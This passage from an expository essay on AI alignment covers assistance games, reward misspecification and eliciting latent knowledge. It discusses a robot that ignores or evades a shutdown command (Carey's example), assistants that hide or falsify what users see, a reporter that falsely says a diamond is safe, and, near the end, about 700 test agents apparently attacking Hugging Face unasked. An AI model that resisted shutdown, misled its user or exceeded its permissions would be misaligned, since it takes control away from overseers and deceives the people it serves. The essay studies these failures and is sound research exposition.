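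The designers of the Icarus car specify its entire objective as a reward, and its learning algorithm only searches for ways to increase that reward. Shapiro and Gervasio report a proof that the algorithm converges under a common set of mathematical assumptions. It is reasonable to treat the reward as the car's goal because the car, unlike the chauffeur, has no pleasures of its own.

A learning system can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. Suppose every gravel road in training had orange cones at the entrance. A car might learn to avoid cones, even though the reward for shaking the bowl was correct throughout. Its behaviour would look perfect until it came to a gravel road without cones.

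The online post *Reward Function Design* calls failures of the reward function "outer misalignment", one of two categories of alignment problem in a common kind of reinforcement learning. Its clearest example of misalignment is a very capable system that waits for a good opportunity to murder its programmers and users. The argument for functional alignment cannot rule out such a system, because it starts from the assumption that the agent maximises the given reward.

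Designers can also examine the finished agent. *Value Alignment Verification* defines a robot as exactly aligned with a human if its behaviour is optimal under the human's reward function, and proposes a kind of driver's test to check this with a few queries. An examiner could learn a good deal about the fishbowl car from two questions. The car with only an accelerometer answers correctly when asked to choose between gentle and hard driving on tarmac, but fails when asked about the roadworks, because it chooses the gravel. The car that avoids cones would pass both questions if there were cones at the entrance to the gravel road, so the examiner would also need to try a road without them.

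## A machine that must learn what its user wants

The designers of the fishbowl car have to choose its reward before they release it. They could instead build a machine that starts out uncertain about what its user wants and learns this as it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, which later researchers call an assistance game. The human and the robot share a payoff, but the robot has to learn what that payoff depends on.

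The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes somebody's behaviour and infers which reward that behaviour would maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it alone. The first is that a robot that watched people in the morning and inferred that they want coffee could end up wanting coffee itself. They solved this by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximising the human's reward. The second is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently shows little about where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

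### The rules of the game

In symbols, the game is *M* = ⟨*S*, {*Aᴴ*, *Aᴿ*}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, *γ*⟩. The parts are as follows:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in. Both players see the current state *s*.
- *Aᴴ* and *Aᴿ* are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, *θ*, describes what the human wants, and only she observes it.
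- *R*(*s*, *aᴴ*, *aᴿ*; *θ*) is the reward that both players receive.
- *P*₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and *θ*. Both players know these probabilities.
- *γ*, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count.

At each step, the players observe the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Each follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …, where *Rₜ* is the reward at step *t*.

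The human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot increases her payoff, and the robot has the same reason to learn. The payoff does not need to reward teaching or learning directly. In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the robot also had to discover a hidden goal, but the human was part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach.

### One planner with one unknown

Team problems are hard to solve in general, but an assistance game is easier because *θ* is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision maker:

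1. Imagine a planner who sees everything that both players see, but not *θ*.
2. At each step, the planner gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make staples if *θ* is below a half, and paperclips otherwise".
3. The human applies the rule to her own *θ*. The planner sees what she does and updates the probability of each possible *θ*.
4. The planner therefore faces an ordinary decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and have general methods for solving it.

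Only *θ* is hidden, so the number of states in the new problem is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. The planner doesn't need the whole history, because the current probabilities contain everything the history revealed about *θ*. There is therefore a best pair of policies in which the robot tracks only the state of the world and its belief about *θ*.

The new problem can still be very large, because the planner chooses among rules instead of single actions. With three human actions and ten possible values of *θ*, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider at every step. The reduction also assumes that the players can agree on their policies beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement.

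### Paperclips and staples

Their main example has two steps. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples whenever *θ* is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that *θ* lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It therefore expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, more than the 50 it would get from making 50 of each. On average, her items are worth 1.5 and the robot's 67.5, for a total of 69.

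This works badly when she is almost indifferent. At *θ* = 0.49, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot adds 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, her own items would have been worth 0.02 less, but the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50.

She should therefore make one of each whenever this brings a higher total. Making staples brings a total of 2(1 − *θ*) + 90(1 − *θ*) = 92(1 − *θ*), while making one of each brings 1 + 50 = 51. The two totals are equal at *θ* = 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry the range where she should make one of each ends at 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same thresholds.

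| How the human chooses | Values of *θ* at which she makes one of each | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| As if alone | 0.5 only | 69.00 |
| To teach the robot | 0.446 to 0.554 | 69.27 |
| By dividing the range into thirds | 0.333 to 0.667 | 68.11 |
| As if alone, with a robot that already knows *θ* | 0.5 only | 69.28 |

A human who acts as if alone in effect tells the robot only which item she prefers. If she acts to teach the robot, she also tells it when she hardly has a preference, and the result is nearly as good as if the robot were fully informed. Dividing the range of preferences into thirds works worse than not teaching at all, because the robot then makes 50 of each item even for people with a fairly strong preference.

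A robot that expects its user to act as if alone takes one of each to mean that *θ* is exactly 0.5, so it makes 50 of each, which is what the teacher wants. The teacher's advantage averages only 0.4%, but it is about 9% at *θ* = 0.49. The example proves that acting as if alone is not always best, even when the robot expects it.

### Driving a robot around a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a larger simulated task. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot acts alone from a random starting position in the second half. The reward at each location depends on either 3 or 10 features, and the robot has to infer how much each one counts.

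The simulated human either collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration or balanced collecting reward against showing the robot accurately where the rewards were. In one example, on a grid with two valuable areas, the human who only collected reward went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the human who was also teaching visited both areas.

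The experiment tried both kinds of demonstration on each of 500 random reward functions. Teaching did better on all three measures: the reward lost because of the robot's mistaken estimate (its regret), the error in the estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour that the true and estimated rewards would produce. The differences were statistically significant (*F* > 962, *p* < 0.0001). No people took part, so the results show that such teaching would help but not whether real users would do it.

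A follow-up experiment varied how closely the robot expected the human to follow the best route. Regret was lowest when the robot expected her to follow it moderately closely. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects her to move randomly. It also has trouble if it expects her to follow the best route perfectly, because many different rewards have the same best route and she cannot show it which one is hers.

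### A contrast with economics

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human the principal and the robot the agent, but they distinguish their problem from the one in economics, where agents are people with desires of their own. They argue that misalignment in AI arises "entirely from the information asymmetry" between principal and agent, because if designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into the robot.

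This is true by assumption within the game. In the paperclips example, telling the robot *θ* removes the whole loss, while a bonus would have no effect. The agent here also doesn't know what his principal wants, whereas Holmström's principal doesn't know what her agent did. The contrast is only with the theory of incentives, since economists had already studied agents without desires of their own in the theory of teams.

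The claim is less convincing for actual machines. It assumes that a machine given the correct reward will pursue it, which the car that learned to avoid orange cones did not do. Knowing more about the user's wishes also would not stop a shopping agent from favouring its provider's partners. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to economics. It attributes the problem to incomplete or incorrect incentives, and gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses.

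Conflicts of interest can also return when the robot serves more than one person. Suppose Ann and Bob share the robot from the paperclips example, with *θ* = 0.6 for her and 0.3 for him. The robot asks for these numbers and maximises the sum of their payoffs. If both are honest, it makes 50 of each item, and Ann and Bob each get a payoff of 50. If Ann claims that her *θ* is 1, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 54 to her and 27 to Bob.

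Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to this problem. In one of their games, people show their preferences by making real choices before the robot acts. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose something they like less, which discourages lying.

### When the robot starts with the wrong beliefs

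A robot in an assistance game can learn only preferences that it considers possible. Suppose its designers are certain that nobody's *θ* is above 0.4, and they build the robot on that assumption. The robot will still believe that the human prefers staples, however many paperclips she makes. If her *θ* is really 0.9, the robot will make 90 staples, worth 9 to her, when it could have made 90 paperclips, worth 81.

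Hadfield-Menell and others argued that a robot uncertain about its user's wishes has a reason to let her switch it off, because it learns something about what she wants from her decision to do so. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that this argument fails if the robot's model of her reward is wrong, and showed how such an error can lead the robot to ignore the off switch.

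In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 if *θ* = 0 and −50 if *θ* = 1, with equal chances of each, while a safe plan is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which values the risky plan at 54 when *θ* = 1. That robot always chooses the risky plan, whatever the human recommends. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and *θ* is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if the robot chooses the better plan in every other case, the average is about −1.

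Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot can weigh it against its faulty reward. A robot with a built-in rule to obey the command can do better. The human recommends the safe plan and then orders a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. The payoff is 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will take a route on which the command doesn't work if it can find one.

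Carey illustrated the problem with a sign error but noted that a wrong prior could also cause it. A very broad prior would avoid some of these mistakes, but a robot cannot practically reason over every possible world and set of values. Carey therefore recommended a small, separately verified shutdown module that would still work when other parts of the system were wrong. The robot must also have no reason to disable or avoid the module, which is harder to arrange.

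A prior can cause problems even if it rules nothing out. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot each have one more block to add to a stack of two. Both blocks belong at the side if the structure should be wide, but if it should be tall, one belongs at the side and the other on top.

Suppose the human wants the wide structure, but the robot gives that a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, it infers that someone who wanted the tall structure would have done the same half the time. It therefore raises the probability of "wide" to only a third and puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side. They build the tall structure either way, so she cannot correct the robot in time.

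### Whether the human is teaching

The robot could do better if it expected her to teach. It would then reason that a person who wanted the tall structure would have put her block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean "wide". Researchers call such a robot pragmatic, and they call a robot literal if it assumes that people act as if they were alone. Which robot does better depends on its users. If one user in five wants the wide structure, the share who get what they want is as follows.

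| | Human teaches | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Pragmatic robot** | 100% | 60% |
| **Literal robot** | 80% | 80% |

The pragmatic robot does badly with people who aren't trying to teach it. Half of those who want the tall structure happen to put their block at the side, and the robot takes this as a signal that they want the wide one, so it builds that instead.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the order in this table holds in any game where the players share a payoff. Let *H*₀ be a human who acts as if alone and *R*₀ the literal robot, which is the best response to her. Let *H*₁ be a human who teaches and *R*₁ the pragmatic robot, the best response to *H*₁. If *U* is the shared payoff, then

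*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of human it is designed for. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a non-teacher does. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a non-teacher, so the literal robot is the safer choice if designers don't know which kind of user to expect.

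Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through small grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Everyone had to reach a goal worth 10 points, but some had been told that a learner would watch their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

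Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the reward function correctly slightly more often than the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason seems to be that people taught in different ways or not at all. The model of a teacher fit only 70% of these participants better than the model of someone acting as if alone did. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Since the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

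A better model of human behaviour would not necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still be worse for inferring their goals. When they gave the pragmatic robot a more predictive model, its guesses did not improve.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. One user in five cannot get the structure they want from the literal robot, but every user can get it from the pragmatic one by choosing where to put one block. This is a good argument for a robot that people use every day, because they can learn how it interprets them. It is weaker for first-time users, who may not know that the robot treats where they put the block as a signal.

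Their guarantee covers games in which the human can signal each goal without giving up any reward. The paperclips example is not one of these games, since a teacher at *θ* = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward. They tested their method on the block-building task computationally, without human participants, so the test does not overturn Milli and Dragan's findings about real people.

### Houses in Minecraft

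Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of assistance games in which finding the best policies is about as easy as if the robot already knew the goal. Most assistance games are much harder to solve, and for years researchers studied only small ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

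In this game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

A standard learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this task. The untrained assistant placed most of its blocks wrongly, so it soon learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the training to encourage building, the assistant contributed only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded it only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

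AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. A neural network takes the history so far and outputs promising actions, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of which block belongs at each location, and a prediction of the human's next action. The search uses the last two in place of the actual goal and the human's actual next action, which the assistant cannot observe.

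The assistant also needs a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted human actions poorly, while models that copied people predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with some planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicted what the human would do next, as code completion does, and the other also learned to imitate an expert helper. All three worked with the same simulated human.

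| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the human placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In a study, 16 people each built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

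These results show that many researchers were wrong to assume large assistance games are hopeless. However, Laidlaw and colleagues trained only the assistant, while the simulated human followed a fixed policy, so they solved half of the original game, in which the human also adapts to the robot. They did not compare AssistanceZero with a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's ratings. They outline but do not build an assistance game for language models, in which chat messages are the actions, one model plays the user and another judges whether the task is complete.

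*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for games in which a human and an assistant interact repeatedly and learn as they go. The algorithms' total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems are the same, which most experts doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, so a method such as AssistanceZero may still do much better on a particular game.

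### What the robot does not have to learn

The robot begins without knowing *θ*, but it knows nearly everything else in the model. Both players see the same state, though later versions of the game drop this assumption. They also both know the available actions, the set of possible rewards and the prior probabilities. In Minecraft, for example, the person and the assistant see the same grid and distinguish the same ten block types.

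Carey shows what can go wrong if the human and the robot don't distinguish the same actions. Suppose the robot follows the human's instructions for a while, then starts making its own decisions if its model has predicted those instructions well. Suppose also that it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose the good one every time and concludes that its predictions are perfect, then takes over and performs the bad one every time.

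Hadfield-Menell's thesis reaches a similar conclusion about rewards. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may keep making mistakes however long it observes her. The thesis also describes a game in which the person uses her actions purely as signals. This can work extremely well, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the signals differently from how she encodes them.

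The garden owner would have this problem with a robot that represents her preferences with only one number, the value she places on a bed without weeds. Like her gardener, it counts every plant that nobody planted as a weed. When it sees her pull up the dandelions and leave the foxgloves, it infers that she cares moderately about weeds, because she removed some but not all. It becomes more certain of this as it keeps watching, but no value of the number would make it spare the foxgloves.

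## Willing assistants that see or conceive things differently

The robot that treats foxgloves as weeds pursues its owner's goal but lacks a concept she uses. A willing assistant can also fail because it and the person it helps see different parts of the situation. The basic assistance game excludes this problem, since both players see the whole state of the world.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, dropped that assumption. In their game, the human and the assistant still receive the same payoff and know which states are possible, but each makes separate observations. The assistant's actions can also change what the human sees. This is already common, since an assistant that searches the web and returns a summary affects what its user reads.

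### A list with missing entries

An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her a more informative observation. Here, one observation is more informative than another if one could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first, but not the other way round.

An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. Suppose it installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, on a remote machine that keeps no log by default. The installation works half the time. The user can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment's expected payoff is −0.5, so she does nothing. The best assistant switches the log on first, so that she runs the experiment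 only if the installation worked, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5.

But suppose the user asks which versions of CUDA she can install. Three are available, and only one is compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can only hide entries on the list, not send her a message. If it shows all three, she has to guess and gets a working version one time in three. If it hides the two incompatible versions, she gets a working one every time.

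In every best pair of policies for this game, the assistant hides incompatible versions, even though showing the full list carries no direct penalty. The user can benefit without a prearranged code, because she can take the list at face value and install whatever is on it.

### Why the shorter list can tell her more

This seems to contradict the basic rule of decision theory that extra information never makes a single decision maker worse off, because she can always ignore it.

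Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the user doesn't know the policy, the assistant might be hiding versions at random for all she knows, and hiding two entries only removes information. But if she knows that it always hides exactly the incompatible versions, the short list tells her which versions will work, which the full list would not. The short list still omits which other versions are available, but it is not strictly less informative, because each list gives her information that the other lacks.

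Every game of this kind has a best pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere in this broader sense. If the assistant could switch to a policy that had the same effects but gave the human more information, she could use it to work out what she would otherwise have seen, and act as before. The old rule therefore holds for a team of two, provided the human knows how the assistant decides what to show her.

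The proviso matters because a user who takes the short list at face value installs the right version but wrongly believes that the other two are unavailable. She may pass this on to a colleague whose software needs one of them. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a user who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities, but that does little to help a user who doesn't know it.

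### What talking would fix

The assistant could simply have written "take the second one". If it can send the user unlimited messages without penalty, at least one of the best pairs of policies involves no hiding. Emmons and colleagues don't think this rules out hiding in practice, because messages take time to read and the user and assistant may not understand each other.

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. Suppose she picks one of two computers for a small job today, and the assistant will pick one for a larger job tomorrow. She cares a lot whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of ordinary processor. Both of today's computers have ordinary processors, so the assistant would learn only which brand she prefers. But it can change the description so that one of them appears to have graphics processors,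 and then learn from her choice which type of processor she prefers, which matters for tomorrow's job.

Suppose the right brand is worth 1 today, the right type is worth 10 tomorrow, and the assistant starts with no idea of either preference. With an honest description, she gets 1 today and an average of 5 tomorrow, or 6 in total. With the false one, she picks the right brand only half the time, but the assistant chooses the right type tomorrow, so the total averages 10.5. In this case the assistant interferes even in the broader sense.

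If she can state her preference, she gets 11 and the assistant has no reason to mislead her. Stating her preferences would not help with the software list, because there the assistant has the missing information and needs a way to tell her. If both can send messages freely, the assistant no longer has either reason to interfere.

A third reason, which applies even without private information, is that people can choose better when they see less detail. Suppose one setting for a command is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the user the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. A user who reads the manual picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference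 is 1, and almost never when it is 7. If she reads the summary instead, she expects a difference of 4 and errs about 2% of the time. The summary raises her average payoff from 3.86 to 3.93. Stating her preferences would not change this, since the assistant already knows them.

This gain is small and depends on the model of error. The simulations also involved no people. A simulated user chose among five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. Hiding products always lowered the payoff when the assistant had no private information, and raised it more often the more the assistant knew.

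In all these games, the payoff depends on what happens, so the assistant gains nothing by just making the user feel better about it. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that also includes the person's satisfaction, which may depend on trust and expectations. A robot with this reward might slow down to win back a nervous user's trust, but it might equally gain by hiding a failure. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can use the same influence to help or harm people, but argue that ignoring this influence would be riskier than modelling it. In their preliminary study, observers could tell quite well whether the person steering a robot had been told to steer it competently. This shows that a robot's movements affect people's opinion of it, but does not show that the robot can safely manage that opinion.

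### Moving a goal into a new model

The players in these games observe different things but share one list of possible states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered what happens when that list changes. A programmer defines an agent's utility over the states in a model that the programmer understands. The agent then finds a more accurate model with different states, and its utility function is undefined for those states. For example, a goal about the movement of atoms has no obvious meaning in a quantum model without atoms as clearly defined objects.

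De Blanc's solution is a translation *φ* that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new state is then worth the average of the old utilities. To find *φ*, a program looks for a translation, and a second one in the opposite direction, that meet two conditions as closely as possible:

- Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as staying in the first model.
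- Both models should predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The table shows the best translation the program found. The last column applies that translation to a different goal, in which the four old positions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

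| New position | Old position | Value if only the right end counts | Value if the old positions are worth 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt, because it covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

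The agent's body connects the two models, because its sensors and possible movements stay the same in both. De Blanc could have avoided translation by defining the goal over sensor readings alone, much as the designers of the fishbowl car based its reward on what it perceived. He objects that such a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and that the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

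A translation based on structure cannot add a preference that the old utility function left out. Suppose a gardening robot's first model has one category for plants that nobody planted, each worth −1. Its new model separates foxgloves from dandelions. Both match the old category most closely, so both are worth −1, and the robot pulls up the foxgloves even though it can now tell them from dandelions.

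### Two reporters with the same marks

One can try to extract the machine's knowledge in the user's terms instead of moving the user's goal into the machine's model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that protects a diamond. A machine-learning model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera. The model must represent the tampering in some form, because otherwise it could not predict the false picture.

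The owner therefore wants a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases they can judge for themselves, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, works out what the predictor's internal variables imply about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video.

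| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering clumsily with the camera | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake | "No" | "Yes" |

Because nobody can label the fourth case correctly, the training data contain only cases like the first three. Both reporters answer those identically, so the data provide no evidence for preferring the translator. If a tampered video fools the people who write the labels, the simulator scores better than the translator because it repeats their mistake.

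More cameras might help, but the owner and the predictor would still use different concepts. The owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in the thief's bag or abroad. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, or use variables that have no human names. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its operator all its laser measurements of distance. The drone can work out the shapes of objects from these measurements, but the operator cannot interpret them.

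Christiano and colleagues put forward a series of remedies and looked for a counterexample to each.

| Remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Have a person plan the tampering and label the result | The simulator reasons like a person who checks every trick that people could think of. |
| Use AI assistants to teach the labellers more | The predictor may still know things that people could not learn at a reasonable cost. |
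| Give the labellers the best predictive model available | It may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond. |
| Prefer simpler reporters | If the predictor's model is very large, translating it may be more complicated than imitating a person. |
| Prefer reporters that compute less | Imitating a person may be quick on the questions used in training. |

Their standard is deliberately strict. They reject a remedy if it fails in even one plausible case, however rare. The counterexamples therefore don't show that training would usually produce a simulator. In 2021, the three expected either significant progress towards a solution by the end of 2022 or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

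The theorem of Friedl and colleagues is a result of the second kind. They imagine a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its trainers have the same measurements but never observe whether the sun was shining, so their feedback cannot depend directly on sunshine. A system that predicts the trainers' verdict gets the same feedback as an honest one wherever that verdict is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still work most of the time, and the theorem does not cover strategies that use more than behaviour.

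### Looking inside the model

A reporter's internal workings might show whether it is a translator or a simulator when its answers do not. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that searches a language model's internal states, without using labels, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation confident and opposite values. Truth has this property, but so do other features, such as whether a character in the text agrees with the statement.

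*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and several others under less favourable conditions. The methods used either no labels or labels only for much easier questions. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. In another, the methods had to judge whether political statements were accurate, and most detected political leaning instead. Other tests used training sets with almost no malicious examples, or mixed maths with political opinions that have no correct answer.

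No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The test with the agreeing character resembles the vault case, because a method can fail it by finding what somebody believes instead of what is true. The experiments used two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so stronger models might give different results.

Another approach trains a second language model to read the first one's internal states and answer questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a general version, trained on tasks such as guessing the words before or after a given point in a text. The trainers can check the oracle's answers on those tasks, but the original problem remains for questions whose answers nobody can check, although the oracle at least starts from the internal states rather than the video. Its confidence may be a poor guide to its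 accuracy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which examined four such systems, reports that a model's stated confidence may not reflect signs of uncertainty in its internal states.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the reporter's training but varies the quality of the evaluation and tells the model how good each evaluation is. After training, users would ask for the answer that suits an ideal evaluator. The method requires trainers to know how reliable their own judgements are. The model would presumably also have to extrapolate from the evaluators used in training to a better one, and a simulator could do so by imagining a cleverer human who is still wrong about the diamond.

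### Showing, asking and talking

People can also try to give the machine the concepts it lacks. In work by the roboticist Andreea Bobu and her co-authors, a person teaches a robot a missing feature by moving its arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot fits a function that falls steadily along this path and adds it to the features its reward can depend on.

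This works without a shared word for the feature, but only if the robot can detect the difference between the start and the end of the path. A robot with a camera could learn to tell foxgloves from dandelions this way, but the car with only an accelerometer could not learn about gravel. The person also has to notice that a feature is missing, which usually happens after something has gone wrong.

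Asking questions puts more of the work on the assistant. Suppose a bed contains 200 seedlings of four kinds. A robot that can tell the kinds apart needs to ask "May I pull this up?" only four times, about one plant of each kind. It doesn't need to know what the owner means by "weed", only that they are both looking at the same plant. A robot that distinguishes only planted from unplanted seedlings would ask about one unplanted seedling. If that were a dandelion and she said yes, the robot would pull up every unplanted seedling, including the foxgloves she wanted to keep. It could avoid this by asking about all 200, but answering could take her as much work as weeding the bed herself.

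Language lets her cover many cases at once. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that robust alignment between any two agents is impossible without it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
2. Value-alignment problems have the same structure, so they are mainly problems of unequal information too.
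3. Solving such a problem requires a way to transfer information, and a more complex problem requires a more powerful way.
4. Language is uniquely powerful in this respect.
5. Sufficiently complex alignment therefore requires language.

LaCroix attributes much of this power to compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how they fit together. This lets people produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences with a limited vocabulary. The owner can say "Leave the foxgloves unless they shade the roses", and a gardener who has never heard that sentence knows what to do. If they had only the words "low" and "high", the owner could not give that instruction.

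The first premise fits the ice-cream errand better than the foxglove case, where neither party knew there was anything to communicate. The fourth premise can also be challenged, because the Minecraft assistant learned that a wall was too high when its partner removed a few blocks, without either saying a word. LaCroix can reply that building a small house is too simple to count. But unless his measure of complexity is independent of whether a task requires language, his conclusion is true by definition.

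He claims only that language is necessary, and he assumes that the two parties share conventional meanings. The American pilots over Iraq all spoke English but did not share a meaning for "aircraft". Fluency also does not guarantee a truthful report. The human simulator in the vault could understand the owner's question perfectly and answer in good English, but falsely tell her that the diamond was still there.

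## AI agents in 2026: conflicting aims or misread instructions

Current language-model agents can work for hours or days on an instruction in ordinary English, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. An incentive theorist would ask what the agents stood to gain, while a team theorist would ask what they knew and how they understood the task.

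### Agents that supervise other agents

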